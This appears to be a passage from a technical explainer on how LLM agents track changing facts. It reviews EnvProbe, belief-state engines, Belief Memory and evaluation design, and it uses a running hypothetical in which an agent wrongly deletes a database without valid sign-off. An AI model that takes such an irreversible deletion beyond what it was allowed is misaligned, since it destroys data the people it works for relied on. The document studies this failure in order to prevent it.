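The repair to try first depends on what the output contained. If the copy command prints "done" after skipping rows, the agent has read the output correctly, and telling it to read more carefully won't help. The command needs fixing, as the light did at Three Mile Island. If the output did show that rows were skipped, a better repair is to make the agent state what it has just seen, as the estimate, verify and update routine does.

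The email experiment showed that restoring a forgotten instruction helps a lot but doesn't fully solve the problem. Instead of having the agent check for changes it can't see, developers can set up an alert that adds a line to its text whenever someone connects to the old database. An alert takes none of the agent's steps, but it only covers changes that somebody anticipated. When the agent knows the facts but doesn't use them, developers can also train it to act on its beliefs, though a program that blocks the command is safer if the command is irreversible.

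Suppose 40 of 100 runs end in a wrongful deletion. The evaluator traces 4 to misread output, 12 to the forgotten sign-off rule, 18 to the colleague's unseen return and 6 to facts the agent knew but didn't use. Better compaction could prevent at most the 12 deletions traced to the forgotten rule. It will prevent fewer if the manager, when asked, approves the deletion without knowing that the colleague is back. The evaluator can check this by replaying those 12 runs from a saved copy with the rule restored. If 5 still end in a wrongful deletion, the repair prevents 7.

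### How EnvProbe ranks facts for checking

In this example, the most common lapse calls for more checks, but an agent can't check everything before every step. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off between looking a fact up, which is reliable but resource-intensive, and predicting it with a model, which takes few resources but is error-prone. EnvProbe, which Song and Cai introduced in June 2026, is a method for choosing which facts to look up.

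The agent keeps a table of what it believes. Before each action, EnvProbe gives every fact in the table a score:

score = importance + dependency + time since last check + uncertainty

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Importance comes from weights set for the task. Dependency is highest if the fact could directly block the next planned action, lower if the link is indirect, and zero if there is no link. The time since the last check is the agent's own estimate in steps, divided by 10 and capped at 1. Uncertainty is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence. If the highest-scoring fact scores at least 1.5, the agent checks it and writes the true value into its table. In the main experiments, each check used one of the run's 30 steps, and the agent could make at most seven checks.

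With invented values, the scores just before the deletion might be:

| Fact | Importance | Dependency | Time | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is writing to the old database | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Whether the backup finished | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| How much disk space is left | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

EnvProbe would check on the colleague first, even though the agent is 95% sure that nobody is writing. A method that used only uncertainty would check the disk first. The time score would need adjusting for a 300-step job, because it treats a fact last checked 10 steps ago the same as one last checked 200 steps ago.

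#### Results in three environments

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe in three simulated environments. In ToolDAGWorld, the agent runs software tools that depend on one another and can become unavailable. ObjectStateWorld has rooms with objects that move and locks that change. In GraphNavWorld, the agent finds its way through a network whose connections open and close. The agent was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents.

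On the tool tasks, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were right at the end of a run with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it made checks at fixed intervals. The gain was smaller on the other two environments, which test spatial knowledge, from 30.3% to 34.1%.

Song and Cai then removed parts of the score and repeated the tool tasks.

| Score used to choose checks | Beliefs right at the end |
|---|---|
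| All four parts | 43.1% |
| Without importance | 27.1% |
| Without dependency | 31.0% |
| Without time since last check | 40.5% |
| Without uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Importance and dependency only | 49.1% |

Importance and dependency accounted for most of the benefit, and both come from the structure of the task rather than from the agent's account of itself. However, part of that benefit may come from how accuracy is measured. Song and Cai define accuracy as the plain share of facts that are right, but describe it in an appendix as weighted by importance. If the accuracy figure was weighted, a method that favours important facts would have an advantage.

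There is also little direct evidence of how the checks helped on the tool tasks. On the spatial tasks, 73.5% of EnvProbe's checks corrected a wrong belief, compared with 55.0% of random checks. On the tool tasks, where accuracy improved most, the log recorded no useful checks. Song and Cai attribute this to a fault in how the scorer handled facts that had no value yet.

#### What a check costs

Dropping uncertainty from the score made beliefs more accurate, but the agent finished fewer tasks. Its success rate on the tool tasks fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, or from about 45 of 220 runs to 18. Song and Cai explain this by the steps that checks use up, and they give an upper limit on the chance of success:

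P(success) ≤ η × (H − C) / K

H is the number of steps in the run, C is the number of checks, K is the number of useful actions the task needs, and η is the chance that an action is useful. The limit never exceeds 1. The tool tasks need a chain of nine actions. If η were 0.3, the limit for 30 steps without checks would be 0.3 × 30 / 9 = 1, which would not constrain the result. Seven checks would lower the limit to 0.3 × 23 / 9, or about 0.77. To bring the limit back to 1, the checks would have to prevent enough mistakes to raise η to about 0.39.

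This explains the general downside of checking, but not all of the fall to 8.2%. Uncertainty can only add to a fact's score, so removing it while keeping the threshold at 1.5 should lead to fewer checks. Which checks the agent made, and when, probably mattered too. The version that used only importance and dependency had the most accurate beliefs and succeeded in 15.9% of runs, which is not significantly different from 20.5%. It is therefore a better starting point than the version that drops uncertainty alone.

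#### Why uncertainty misses confident mistakes

A method that checks only the facts an agent doubts will never check a false belief the agent is sure of. If the agent is sure of a share p of its false beliefs, the method can find at most 1 − p of them. With p at 94%, it would miss at least 94 of every 100.

Song and Cai put this share at 94% in their main analysis, and between 85% and 99% in others. But the figure they treat as standard, 92%, is the share of confident beliefs that were wrong. The formula needs the share of wrong beliefs that were confident, which can be very different. For example, if an agent has 100 confident beliefs, 92 of them wrong, and another 92 wrong beliefs that it doubts, only half of its wrong beliefs are confident. The argument against relying on uncertainty still holds, but the size of the problem is less certain than these figures make it seem.

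#### Whether checking beat not checking

EnvProbe beat checks at fixed intervals, but on the spatial tasks it scored 34.1%, lower than an agent that never checked. Song and Cai report scores of 38.7% and 35.2% for that agent and one that checked only what it was unsure of, but it is unclear which score belongs to which agent. The order of the names suggests that the agent without checks scored 38.7%, while the layout of other rows suggests 35.2%.

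Both comparisons use 440 runs and the same rate of change, but they probably don't come from the same runs with the same scoring, because the agent that checked what it was unsure of scores at least 35.2% in one row and at most 30.7% in the next. So we can't conclude from these figures that EnvProbe did worse than no checking, but they also undermine the claim that it reduced errors on spatial tasks. Song and Cai report that the version using only importance and dependency beat all the baselines on those tasks, in both accuracy and task success.

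Checks can lower overall accuracy because each check takes the place of an ordinary action. A check reveals one fact, while an action such as entering a room may reveal several.

#### Whether beliefs failed before actions

Measuring an agent's beliefs could give early warning of invalid actions if the beliefs go wrong first. Song and Cai recorded when the shares of correct beliefs and valid actions each first fell below 60%. In 2,210 spatial runs, beliefs fell below 60% first in 49.0% and actions in 1.3%, and beliefs led by 2.4 steps on average. But belief accuracy started near or below 60% in many of these runs, which made beliefs more likely to cross the threshold first.

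In 603 runs of the tool tasks, beliefs got worse first in 49.6% and actions in 50.4%. A single false belief about a required tool can make the next call fail while most of the table is still right. Similarly, in the database move, an agent could be right about everything except the colleague. An average score would not reveal that error, so the facts that could make deletion harmful need separate checks.

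### What to check before deletion

For an ordinary step, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than the mistake it is likely to prevent:

check if p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the belief is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong belief, and c is the effort of checking. The estimate of p should come from measured error rates, because confident mistakes don't show up in the agent's own confidence. In the scoring example, Agent B got 11 of 40 facts wrong when it had not seen them for more than 50 steps, and 3 of 100 when it had seen them in the last ten. If a mistake takes 20 steps to correct and a check takes one, the expected loss is 5.5 steps for an old fact (0.275 × 20) and 0.6 for a recent one (0.03 × 20), so only the old fact is worth checking.

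Deletion is different because the loss may be permanent. A safer rule is to check every fact that would make the deletion wrong if it were false, however confident the agent is, unless nothing could have changed it since the last check. For the database move, that means four checks in this order:

1. Make the old database read-only, with the administrator's permission, and confirm that nobody can write to it.
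2. Compare the contents of all 12 tables in both databases, not just the row counts.
3. Confirm that the backup finished and that a sample of it can be restored.
4. Read the sign-off rule in the saved original instructions, and confirm that the approval covers the database as it is now.

Disk space isn't on the list because it no longer matters after the copying is complete. Blocking writes comes first because a check can go out of date while the agent does the others. If a colleague has a 20% chance of returning over 50 steps, the chance of returning during any four of them is about 1.8%. That risk is small, but a read-only setting removes it with one command.

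The program that runs the agent should hold the deletion command until all four checks have passed. A rule that exists only in the agent's text is a weaker safeguard, because the agent may lose it or fail to apply it.

### Keeping the belief outside the model

Checks refresh one fact at a time, while several other designs give the model a continuous record of what is uncertain. These designs differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the environment in advance.

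#### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder use a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, to update the agent's beliefs. After every action and observation, it calculates the probability of each possible state. The model receives those probabilities instead of the history, so two histories that lead to the same probabilities produce the same prompt.

They tested the engine with GPT-4o on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the correct door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The model chose the correct door in 38 of 40 games (95%) with the engine. It did so in 32 games (80%) when it had only the latest observation, and in the same number when it kept its own account of its beliefs in words.

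Both comparison agents opened a door on the first turn of every game, relying on a single reading. At 85% confidence, opening a door scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. A second reading that agrees raises the confidence to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and the average score to about +6.7. With the engine, the model listened an average of 1.45 times per game before it opened a door.

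The advantage is only six games and may not be stable. In a separate batch of 25 games with the same settings, the engine's success rate was 84%. On a larger task, attacking a simulated network of six computers, the differences in points were too uncertain to rank the agents, though the one that kept its beliefs in words had the highest average. The abstract mentions six comparison methods and a replication on an open-weight model, but the budget covered only two of the methods and not the replication.

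The engine also needs a complete description of the environment: every possible state and the chance of each change and each observation. For the database move, someone would have to supply figures such as the colleague's 20% chance of returning. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states. Because the model doesn't receive the history, a message about something the designers left out, such as a legal order to keep the records, would never reach it.

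#### The belief-based world model

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let the model keep its history and query a separate program about the current state. In ALFWorld, the agent can query an object's location, and the program returns a list of likely places with probabilities. The program starts with equal probabilities for every place the game can put the object. When the agent searches a place without finding the object, the program rules that place out and divides its probability among the rest. Queries use no steps because they read the program's record rather than interact with the world.

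Kumar and colleagues tested three models in three text-based games and report that the full system, which also warned agents about invalid actions, helped in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve in two games but gained substantially in the third, where it had to explore a grid. When the researchers made some hiding places more likely than others, agents that saw the probabilities found objects sooner than agents that saw only the possible places, but both had similar success rates by the end.

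The smaller models also did better with the belief than with a plain record of what they had seen. Kumar and colleagues conclude that representing uncertainty helps beyond memory alone. But the belief also included the game's rules about where objects can start, which the plain record left out, and those rules are useful. In one task, Sonnet ran out of steps looking for an egg that was in the bin, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. Adding the same rules to the plain record would show how much of the benefit comes from tracking uncertainty.

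An agent that has a tool also has to decide to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could use a simulator to preview the results of their actions. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, the agents often failed to use the simulator when it would have helped, misused its output, or did worse when forced to use it. Simply adding a tool is therefore a weak repair for an agent that doesn't use what it already knows.

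#### Belief Memory

The system in *Belief Memory* (May 2026) needs no model of the environment. It stores rival conclusions with a confidence score for each. After a timeout, for example, an agent might record both "the backup failed" and "the server was busy". New evidence for a conclusion raises its score by this rule, up to a maximum of 0.99:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of evidence)

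A score of 0.7 rises to 0.91 after one new piece of evidence with strength 0.7, and to 0.97 after a second. Evidence for a rival conclusion cuts the score to 0.25. The language model estimates the strength of the evidence, so the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The rule also treats each piece of evidence as independent, so three timeouts from one busy server could make the agent almost certain that the backup failed.

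In ALFWorld, the full system succeeded in 58.7% of tasks, and a version that used half the stored memories succeeded in 59.9%. The next best memory system reached 54.0%, and the success rate with no memory was 22%. When the researchers made the system store single conclusions, success fell to 28.7%. Some rival systems without probabilities did far better than that, so the change may have damaged more than the record of uncertainty.

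The system has a serious flaw in how it handles facts that change unseen. As a note gets older, the system becomes less likely to retrieve it but doesn't lower its confidence score. A note saying that the colleague has paused would still have a score of 0.9 after 200 steps. The sign-off rule would lose priority to newer notes, even though it never changes.

| Design | What someone must know in advance | How it handles an unseen change |
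|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | All possible states and the chances of changes and observations | Adjusts the probabilities over time, if the rates are right |
| Belief-based world model | Where objects can start and how to interpret observations | Doesn't: a searched place stays ruled out |
| Belief Memory | Nothing specific to the environment | Lowers a score only when new evidence contradicts it |

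For the database move, a small engine could track the two or three facts that change at a rate someone can estimate from logs, such as the colleague's activity. The model should keep its history for everything else, although this gives up the engine's guarantee that equal beliefs lead to equal prompts.

### Confirming that the repair worked

After a repair, the evaluator should repeat the measurement with new questions. An agent trained on the old questions may have learned only how to answer them. Even without training, developers may have adjusted the prompt until the agent answered them correctly. The new questions need different facts as well as different wording. For example, they could replace the returning colleague with a scheduled job that starts writing to the old database, or a reporting service that turns out to depend on it.

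Suppose the original agent catches 60% of changes on the old questions and the repaired agent catches 90%. If they catch 60% and 65% on the new questions, most of the apparent improvement was specific to the old ones. The original agent has to answer the new questions too, because a difference in difficulty between the two sets could otherwise hide a real improvement or create a false one.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to rules an agent learns. When an action has an unexpected result, the agent proposes a rule about how the environment works. The rule can guide its actions only after independent tests have supported it. The event that suggested the rule is never enough, and a success that came from following the rule doesn't count as new support. In ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 66.4% of tasks with this system and 42.5% with a matched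 version that didn't use learned rules. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

Likewise, the evaluator shouldn't use the runs that revealed a lapse to confirm that the repair worked. A lapse chosen because it looked worst in a small sample will probably look better next time, even if the agent hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80%, the evaluator needs about 80 changed facts for each version of the agent. If each run has two changes, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, that takes about 48 runs of each version.

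Some of the new runs should contain no relevant change, to show whether the repaired agent raises more false alarms. The evaluator should also record completed tasks, wrongful deletions and steps spent on checks. EnvProbe without uncertainty would have passed a test of beliefs alone, although it finished fewer than half as many tasks.
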